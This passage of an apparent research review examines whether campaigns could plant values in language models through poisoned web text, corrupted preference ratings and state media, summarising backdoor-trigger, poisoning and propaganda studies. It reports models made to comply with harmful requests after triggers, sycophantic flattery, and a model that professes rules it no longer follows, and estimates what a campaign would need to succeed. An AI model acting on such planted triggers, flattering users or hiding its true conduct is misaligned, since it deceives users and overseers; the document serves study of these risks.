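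Three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages with planted text. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what remained. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, so planting text did not change a page's chances much.

A campaign would often need accounts as well. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, only 23% accepted comments from people without an account. If a campaign used only those pages, its chance per page would fall to about 0.03%. Buying advertisements wouldn't help, because most ads load only when a browser opens the page. The team found no text ads among more than a million advertising slots in stored pages.

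The 0.13% is a share of pages, and a comment is a small part of its page. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If a typical page has 1,000 tokens, a campaign that tried to post a comment on every page in Common Crawl would supply about 0.007% of the training tokens, or 0.00007% if it tried one page in every hundred.

### A preference that fades and one that lasts

In their experiment with rival companies, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens were planted. They then tested the models on new sentences in two versions, with the company names swapped, and measured how often a model gave the favoured company's version the higher probability.

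At the highest dose, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 71.5%, 19 points more than a model trained on clean text. A hundredth of that dose raised the score by 11.2 points. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on example conversations, then cut the 19-point gain to 2.6 points. In another version, the planted text had no labels marking questions and answers, so it looked more like an ordinary comment. Instruction tuning cut its effect on the largest model from 18.2 points to −0.3. With labelled text, 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model after tuning, compared with only 14% in the largest. Post-training may therefore remove planted preferences more thoroughly from larger models, although all of these models are tiny by current standards.

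Planted preferences lasted better in an earlier experiment. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. The planted text consisted of conversations in which an assistant preferred one product to another or made a false claim. After two stages of post-training, the models still leaned toward the planted answers more than models trained without the planted text did. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

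Graf and colleagues also used the conversational format for the text whose effect fell to 2.6 points, so the format doesn't explain why these preferences lasted. The two teams used different post-training data and different amounts of planted text, and neither tested which difference mattered.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models need more planted text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained a trigger, which was a particular string of characters, followed immediately by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

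Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, a campaign would need to try to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into a corpus. It might need to try many more pages, because the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, over 30 times the length of a planted comment.

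A hidden trigger is easier to plant than a broad value because the trigger string appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the planted examples. For a broad value, the corpus already contains many honest passages that the model also learns from. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 honest passages on whether the suffering of hens matters, 60% of which hold that it does, and suppose a model learns each view in proportion to how often it appears. If egg producers add 250 passages arguing that it doesn't, that share falls to 59.85%. They would need to add 20,000 to bring it down to 50%.

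Post-training probably also affects the two differently. Ordinary conversations never contain the trigger, so training on them puts little pressure on a model to unlearn it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a trigger for gibberish survived post-training, but a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety afterwards. Safety training directly discourages harmful answers, and it would also discourage many planted values. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training.

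Planted opinions have one advantage over trigger strings because they look like ordinary prose. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65.3% of planted opinions survived, compared with 6.7% of trigger strings.

Their results also suggest that the absolute amount of planted text can matter for preferences. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at a dose of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each received between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens. Before post-training, the smaller model's preference had moved 9.5 points and the larger one's 11.1, although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much text overall. This is only one pair of models, and the web probably contains far fewer direct comparisons of Citroen with Renault than arguments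 about animals.

### Planting descriptions of good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to change how a model acts when its values are at stake. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up roughly 1% of the data. The AI systems behaved well in one version of these documents and badly in another. They tested the models on several thousand choices between two actions, such as whether to make a successor secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

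Without added documents, the model chose the misaligned action, the one against its developers' intentions, 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI cut this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. On questions about situations that no added document covered, the documents about well-behaved AI still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI made no difference. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the original model had little tendency either way for the documents to overcome. A view that the rest of the corpus strongly supports might be harder to change.

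Much of the benefit lasted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. The model given the bad documents throughout training also chose it less often than the original. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

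The timing of the planted documents also affected the results. When the team added the bad documents late in training, the harm persisted after post-training. Good documents added only in a short stage at the end worked nearly as well as good documents spread throughout training, with less than a tenth as many planted tokens. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with the short stage and 13.2% with documents spread throughout. A campaign that posts on the web can't control when its text is used in training.

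A campaign would also struggle to plant as large a share of text as this experiment did. The experiment's 1% is about 150 times the share that comments could supply if a campaign tried to post on every page in Common Crawl. The planted documents also described how AI systems behave, which few arguments about farming do.

### Training a model to care about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied a case closer to the farm question. They openly set out to make a model more compassionate toward animals and published their training documents. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,500 synthetic memos, research summaries and news articles. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making, often with invented research findings, and never told the reader to care about animals.

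A second copy of the model learned from a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded both copies on 26 questions, including how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. But the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about animals and the second from only 0.19 million, so the difference in scores can't establish that documents teach values better than questions and answers do.

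The advantage also disappeared with unrelated training. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to tell apart. The first copy had lost about 25 points, while the second had gained 11 without training on any more text about animals. Training on answering questions may have helped the second copy, since unrelated training also raised the scores of a model that had learned nothing about animals.

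Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe the result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that the advantage of documents over questions and answers disappears after 5,000 examples. But they also list an increase in compassion that survives later training among their contributions, and they conclude that documents proved more robust. A separate comparison partly resolves this. After 5,000 unrelated examples, a model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for one trained on documents about urban density. Some of the compassion therefore seems to have lasted, even though documents kept no advantage over questions and answers.

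The documents about animals also made a model's answers more compassionate toward people, even though the documents never mentioned people. If a planted value can spread like this, an audit that tested only answers about hens could miss part of a campaign's effect.

### Replacing facts

A campaign could make factual claims instead of arguing about values. The egg producers, for example, could claim that cages do not injure hens. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied how false claims displace facts that a model has already learned. They further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. Some of this text gave plausible wrong answers, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

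When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and passed 55% when at least 90% was. The abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the effect of an even split. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly stable, so the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones instead of becoming unsure. Their scores on standard tests of truthfulness and alignment hardly changed, so those tests might not reveal the damage.

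These doses are not comparable with the others because they are shares of a small corpus that covers only the 52 facts. Churina and colleagues also did not test whether the false answers survive later post-training. But the results suggest that the balance between false and true statements matters on a subject the corpus already covers. This may explain why 250 documents can plant a trigger in a corpus of any size, since all the text about the trigger is planted. But a larger corpus contains more honest text about hens, so dilution could protect a model's views about them.

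### Why the results on persistence disagree

The largest models in these experiments had about 110 billion parameters. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, and wrote 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained the model on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When tested on cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

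When 164 of the worked examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. A model midtrained to pursue profit was only partly reversed, falling from 92% to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter. In conversation, the model that had abandoned the charter still recited and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who only asked a model about its values could therefore misjudge how it would act.

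| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Planted tokens | First result | Result after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | About 52 million | 19 points toward the favoured company | 2.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 million | No comparable figure | Measurable lean toward planted answers |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion | Misaligned choices 9%, against 45% | 9%, against 34% |
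| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | 5 million | Compassion 76.8%, against 40.4% | 52.2%, against 51.7% |
| Baines and colleagues | 110 billion | 190 million | Charter followed 90% of the time | 13%, with 2% conflicting examples |

The amount of planted text may explain part of the disagreement. The planted preferences and values that clearly outlasted ordinary post-training came from 100 million planted tokens or more, and those that mostly faded came from fewer. (Triggers can need far fewer. The gibberish trigger in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues survived with only about 1 million.) But in the three largest models that Graf and colleagues trained, using a hundred times as much planted text changed the effect that remained after instruction tuning by less than a point. In their smallest model, the same increase raised the remaining effect from 1.8 points to 7.4, which was more than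 the largest model kept, even though the smallest was trained on far fewer planted tokens.

Conflict with later training explains another part. The charter held up as long as no worked example contradicted it. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training data mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, not the deception and power-seeking in their test. But conflict can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated examples removed most of the compassion for animals.

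The method of later training also matters. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, with a model that did not reason before answering, the charter documents raised charter-following by 8 points rather than 34. They also report that researchers at the leading companies disagree about whether such effects last. Researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of documents about a constitution could last through later reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

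A value that contradicts the developer's rules is therefore probably a poor target for a campaign, because post-training will supply many conflicting examples. The egg producers would have a better chance with a question that post-training rarely covers. They would gain even more by getting text into the later training data, where fewer than 100,000 tokens overrode 190 million.

### What nobody has tested

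Nobody appears to have tested a planted moral consensus in a frontier model. To do so, researchers would start with a corpus that contains honest arguments on both sides of a disputed moral question, and add text that seems to come from many independent authors who all take one side. They would then measure the model's answers to many related questions, before and after full post-training. The existing experiments planted company preferences, triggers, false facts, descriptions of AI behaviour, and a value that few other documents in the training data opposed.

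Scale could change the answer in either direction. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a 1% dose would be 100 billion tokens. If the absolute quantity of text matters rather than its share of the corpus, the 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added in their short final stage might be enough, and that is only 0.005% of such a corpus. Supplying even that much through 50-token comments would take more than 7 billion attempts. A government with its own news agencies can supply text more easily. Researchers have also trained models further on Chinese state media.

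The experiments also leave out the AI rankers that companies now use in post-training. These rankers might learn a slant from the same planted text and then reward it. No team has planted text for both sides of a moral dispute to test whether, for example, an animal charity's documents would cancel the effect of the egg producers' documents.

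## Training experiments with corrupted ratings and user feedback

Developers use ratings late in training, when a few examples can outweigh much more text from earlier stages. Anyone with an account, including outsiders, can easily submit a rating by pressing a thumbs-up button. But a rating contains far less information than a document, which limits what a dishonest rater can do.

### What a rating can and cannot do

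Kusaka and colleagues consider an annotator who sees a question and two answers, and controls only which answer is labelled better. If neither answer dismisses the suffering of hens, no label can directly teach the model to dismiss it. The annotator can only pick the less sympathetic answer and hope that the model generalises.

A chatbot user has more freedom than a paid rater because the user also writes the question. They can ask questions that lead the model to make a particular claim some of the time, and approve the claim whenever it appears. A company that sells preference data can write the answers as well. Many experiments let the attacker write the answers, so their results don't apply directly to a paid rater.

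A label records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Someone who picks the egg producers' answer may think hens don't matter or just like short answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, lists culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the rating interface among the things that affect ratings. The reward model has to infer the reason for a preference from what the preferred answers have in common. If the answers that dismiss hens also tend to be shorter, it may learn to favour brevity instead. This ambiguity also makes a campaign harder to detect, because a single biased label looks like an ordinary difference of taste.

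### Random mistakes and directed flips

Reward models tolerate random labeling mistakes fairly well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and trained two reward models on the result. For the model with 86 million parameters, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. For the model with 2 billion, it took 33%. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves pure noise, the scores increasingly followed the length of the answer.

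Randomly flipped labels partly cancel out, so they shift the result less than a campaign that flips the same number in one direction. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that takes hens' suffering into account. If 12 labels are flipped at random, about 7 come from the majority and 5 from the minority, so the tally is still about 58–42. If all 12 come from the majority, the tally becomes 48–52 and the other answer wins.

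An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip even fewer. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. Such an attacker has to know the dataset and pick the most influential comparisons, whereas a paid rater labels whatever the developer sends.

### Whether larger models resist better

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison in *PoisonBench*, testing 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used DPO, which needs no separate reward model. In one test, they rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of the comparisons to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger phrase to the question. After training, the trigger made the most resistant model mention these subjects in 0.7% more of its answers on average, and the most vulnerable one in 82% more.

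In the other test, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the comparisons, again with a trigger, to make the model worse in one respect. A separate reward model then scored the trained model's answers. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, truthfulness by 2 to 20, and honesty by 0 to 12. Truthfulness and honesty, the qualities closest to moral values, were therefore the hardest to damage.

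Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the first test, the effect on the Qwen 2.5 family grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the one with 14 billion parameters, then fell to 54 in the largest. The larger of two Yi 1.5 models was affected less than the smaller. In the second test, the larger models lost more quality in all six families that included several sizes, though they may have started with higher quality. These results are compatible with the finding that a larger reward model is less affected by random swaps, since a larger model may be better both at averaging out noise and at learning a rare but consistent pattern.

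Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of corrupted data can change a model dramatically. They base this on a fitted relationship between the share of corrupted comparisons, r, and the frequency f with which a model mentions the target. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B it is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

For this model and target, each extra percentage point of corrupted data thus multiplies the mentions by about four. But the same formula implies that corrupting 0.1% of the data would raise them only from about 6 to 7 in every 10,000 answers.

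The effect also depends on the trigger. Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla in 6% more of its answers when the trigger was an ordinary short sentence, and in 97% more when it was an out-of-place word. Most models behaved almost normally without a trigger. That suits an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but the egg producers want to influence ordinary conversations about farming, where nobody would type such a word.

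### Flipped labels with and without a reward model

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that false labels were much less effective when training used a separate reward model. They tried to make models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Under DPO, flipping the labels in 2% of the comparisons achieved this every time. When the team instead trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, even flipping 5% had almost no effect.

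The result changed when the researchers also corrupted an earlier stage, in which the model learns from example answers. They replaced 2% of the refusals with harmful answers, or about 90 of the 24,500 examples. Clean preference training afterwards almost eliminated the effect of these examples. But when they corrupted the preference labels as well, all but the smallest model complied with harmful requests. This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. The corrupted examples introduced the behaviour, and the corrupted reward model then rewarded it. A developer who tested each dataset separately could wrongly conclude that both were harmless.

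Sanderson and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning scores answers by fixed rules and uses no human ratings, so false ratings can't affect it. This works for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not for moral questions such as how much a hen's pain should count.

### False claims through the thumbs-up button

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a single user could do with only questions and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, of which 10% rewarded claims about an invented animal. In multiple-choice questions, the model accepted these claims 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the user had worded their own questions. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

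The team also tested false financial news. The model accepted the news in 34% of multiple-choice questions without corrupted ratings, and in 73% with 10,000 ordinary ratings and 100 corrupted ones.

The model had learned to pick false claims from a list, but it seldom repeated them when the researchers asked open questions, as real users do. With up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were corrupted, its answers usually left out what it had learned about the invented animal and the news. With 10,000 ratings, half of them corrupted, it gave corrupted answers to open questions 16% of the time. The team's workshop poster gives 11% for the animal and 8% for the news.

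Computer code was an exception. With the usual 200 corrupted ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new claim. If so, the results for code may be a better guide to moral views than the results for the animal. Arguments that hens matter little already exist in the training text, and a campaign would only have to make the model favour them.

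The training method made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, the corrupted claims reached only 11% in multiple-choice questions, far below the 51% with KTO, and 5% in open answers. The paper nevertheless calls the two methods' results comparable.

Hillel and colleagues also conclude that the number of corrupted ratings matters more than their share. By contrast, Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. As with planted triggers, a lack of opposing ratings may explain the difference. The ordinary ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment came from a general public dataset, so few if any contradicted the false claims. On a disputed moral question, many ordinary ratings would contradict the attacker's claims.

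Hillel and colleagues built the corrupted ratings themselves and put all of them into training, whereas a company can discard suspicious accounts, limit how many ratings it takes from each user, or use only a small sample. It can also combine ratings with other signals and continue training afterwards. The researchers could not test such safeguards because companies keep them private. Their experiment shows what corrupted ratings can do once they are in the training data, but it does not estimate how likely they are to get there.

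### Few tests of opinions

| Experiment | What researchers corrupted | What they tried to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligning to Illusions* | 16–33% of labels, at random | Strength of all learned preferences | Halved |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% of comparisons, with rewritten answers | Mentions of brands and political subjects | Up 0.7 to 82 points after a trigger |
| Fu and colleagues | 5% of comparisons, with swapped labels | Honesty | Down 0 to 12 points after a trigger |
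| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 2% of labels | Refusal of harmful requests | Complied every time after a trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues, reward model | 5% of labels | Refusal of harmful requests | Almost no effect alone |
| Hillel and colleagues | 10% of user ratings | Belief in an invented animal | From 5% to 51–65% in multiple choice |

None of these experiments tried to change a model's position on a disputed moral question. Refusing harmful requests reflects a value, but nearly all developers train models to do it, and the attack stopped the refusals only after a trigger. According to Hillel and colleagues, earlier research mostly changed tone, style or safety filters. In *RLHFPoison*, an early example, Wang, Wu and colleagues studied a malicious annotator who ranks selected texts higher than they deserve.

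*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) comes closest to testing whether corrupted ratings can plant an opinion. Researchers corrupted 10% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF to make a model speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. After the attack, both models they tested did this more often on new questions. The trigger was a topic instead of an odd phrase, as it would have to be for a slant about hens. But 10% is a large share for a campaign to supply, and the team used DPO, the method that was less resistant to false labels in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues.

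### When ordinary users changed ChatGPT

User ratings have already helped make a deployed model worse, without any attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

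OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

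The weight given to user ratings can determine whether a model learns to flatter, even if users' opinions don't change. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If they count for 40%, it loses by 0.2 points.

OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in a trial, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

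The episode is good evidence that public ratings can affect the training of a widely used model and help change its behaviour in ways the developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about campaigns, because the preference for agreement came from users in general, while a campaign would supply a small share of the ratings and push on one subject. OpenAI also made other changes at the same time, including the use of newer data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

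A campaign cannot choose how much weight a developer gives to user ratings, and a low weight is a strong defence when other signals favour a different answer. Suppose the main signal gives a 1-point advantage to the answer that counts hens' suffering, and user ratings again count for 10%. To cancel this, the egg producers would need a 9-point gap in the ratings, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means about 8,100 choices in their favour for every one against. But if the main signal scores the answers equally, even a slight lean in the ratings decides which one scores higher.

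OpenAI also noticed the problem within days, because sycophancy can appear in almost any conversation. A slant on one farming question would appear in very few conversations, so it could go unnoticed for much longer.

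## Audits of deployed models and web archives

Auditors examine models that companies have released and archives of web pages that those models may have learned from, rather than running training experiments. They can find out whether propaganda has reached a corpus and whether a model's answers lean the same way. Showing that the propaganda caused the lean is much harder, because companies keep their training data secret and nobody can compare a commercial model with a copy that never saw the propaganda.

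*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) comes closest to showing that coordinated persuasion campaigns can capture the human values that AI systems learn. It combines six studies, five of which concern China.

### Official wording in Chinese web text

The Chinese government writes some news articles and directs newspapers to print them. Some of these newspapers are commercial, so readers may mistake the articles for independent reporting. Waight and colleagues collected about 423,000 of these scripted articles and another 199,000 from an official app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media. In their first study, they searched for its wording in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl that contains 189 million Chinese-language documents.

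They scored each pair of documents by the five-word sequences the two shared, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold; one judged that 86% involved copying, the other 95%. Matches made up 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the corpus. The rate was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but between 3.28% and 23.98% for those that mentioned political leaders and institutions. By the same method, only 0.13% of the corpus matched an article in Chinese Wikipedia.

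Most of the matching documents share only some passages with state-coordinated media, and only 12% come from a known government or news site. Blocking all those sites would therefore leave most of the official wording in the corpus. The researchers think much of it spread as other people adopted standard official phrases. The 1.64% therefore measures how widely the wording has spread, not the number of propaganda articles. It also doesn't capture the criticism that media control kept out of the corpus, either because censors removed it or because people were afraid to write it.

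Companies don't publish their training corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized the same wording. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it supplied the rest nearly word for word. Three GPT models and two Claude models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

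This is good evidence that the models had trained on the wording, though it could have come from any page that repeated it. The result doesn't measure how much propaganda the models had trained on, because the team chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize, and models can reproduce only a small part of their training text. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for one model with 6 billion parameters.

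### From the corpus to the answers

For the third study, the researchers trained an open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. One copy received scripted articles, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model given no extra Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

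After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the smallest number the team tested, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the articles had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

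The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The 6,400 articles might affect a commercial model far less, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on very little Chinese text and the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it reproduces commercial training.

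The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it. This suggested a way to test commercial models from the outside. If state-coordinated media has shaped a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each question had been asked in. Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When a language model judged the answers to questions about China, the share was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

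Researchers had written those questions, so the fifth study used questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had actually asked in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The sixth study went beyond China and covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The team chose them because one government's media policy could affect most of the text in such a language. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. For countries with little press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable. For those with the freest press, the language made little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical.

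### The same tests on newer models

When the paper appeared in May 2026, its main audits were one to two and a half years old, so the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on models that were current at publication and put the results on a companion site. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to lean further than the older ones. The newer models also completed the state-coordinated phrases far more often, as larger models generally memorize more of their training text.

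Across 38 countries, answers in the national language also tended to be more favourable where the press was less free. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was strong, at −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Good Authority's summary of the research for a general audience, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, shows the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even after two years of improvements in post-training.

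### What else could explain the pattern

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without propaganda. The training experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable. But scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar topics, so their wording or slant must matter too. National pride alone would also make answers more favourable in the national languages of countries with a free press, and the sixth study did not find this.

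A model might also infer from the language that the user is Chinese and produce answers that such a user would like, much as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o flattered its users. The results from free countries also count against this explanation, but less strongly, because people there may enjoy reading criticism of their governments.

Waight and colleagues tested whether some languages simply produce warmer answers about everything. When they asked about the United States and China in the languages of the other countries, the link with press freedom did not appear. The link remained when they compared the national languages with Spanish instead of English, and for three of the four models when they compared them with Chinese. But these comparisons are all relative, so it is unclear from them which of two answers is closer to the truth, and the English answer could be the slanted one.

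The possibility that press freedom is a proxy for something else is harder to dismiss. The 37 countries also differ in wealth and in how much text exists in their languages, and such causes are hard to separate in so small a sample.

The paper acknowledges that each study on its own has other, possibly more benign, explanations, but argues that only media control explains all six. That argument is reasonable, though some steps are better supported than others. Official wording is almost certainly present in open corpora and very likely present in commercial training data. How much it affects commercial models' answers can only be inferred, because nobody outside the companies can remove the text and retrain the models.

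Direct control of a developer still seems to matter more than control of the surrounding text. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, answered 99% of the prompts more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in both English and Chinese.

### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

China's scripted articles were written for Chinese readers, and Waight and colleagues think the articles' influence on AI models has so far been unintentional. The Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to influence AI models. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and they put out some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone visits most of the pages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the material was probably intended for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

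In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the tactic was working. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The test used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The chatbots debunked the stories in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%.

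Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. Four answers did both.

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network had spread, and Alyukov and colleagues object that its prompts were obscure and worded to get past safety filters. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked neutral yes-or-no questions about five of NewsGuard's stories, five equally narrow claims found only on Pravda sites, and three broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The broad questions produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers, while the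 ten narrow ones produced 34 in 320. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so nobody can work out how much of the gap the choice of questions explains. The teams also tested different chatbots, and NewsGuard's report may have prompted corrections between the two tests.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. If only Pravda sites cover a story, a chatbot searching for it will find those sites. This explains where the citations appeared well, but the false answers less well. By their figures, about 14 of the 21 false answers came from Google's Gemini, which never cited a Pravda site. The team could not rule out that some chatbots made things up.

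Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps in coverage, whether or not it aims for them. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore, such as the capture of a village called Volnoye. Claude repeated the contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

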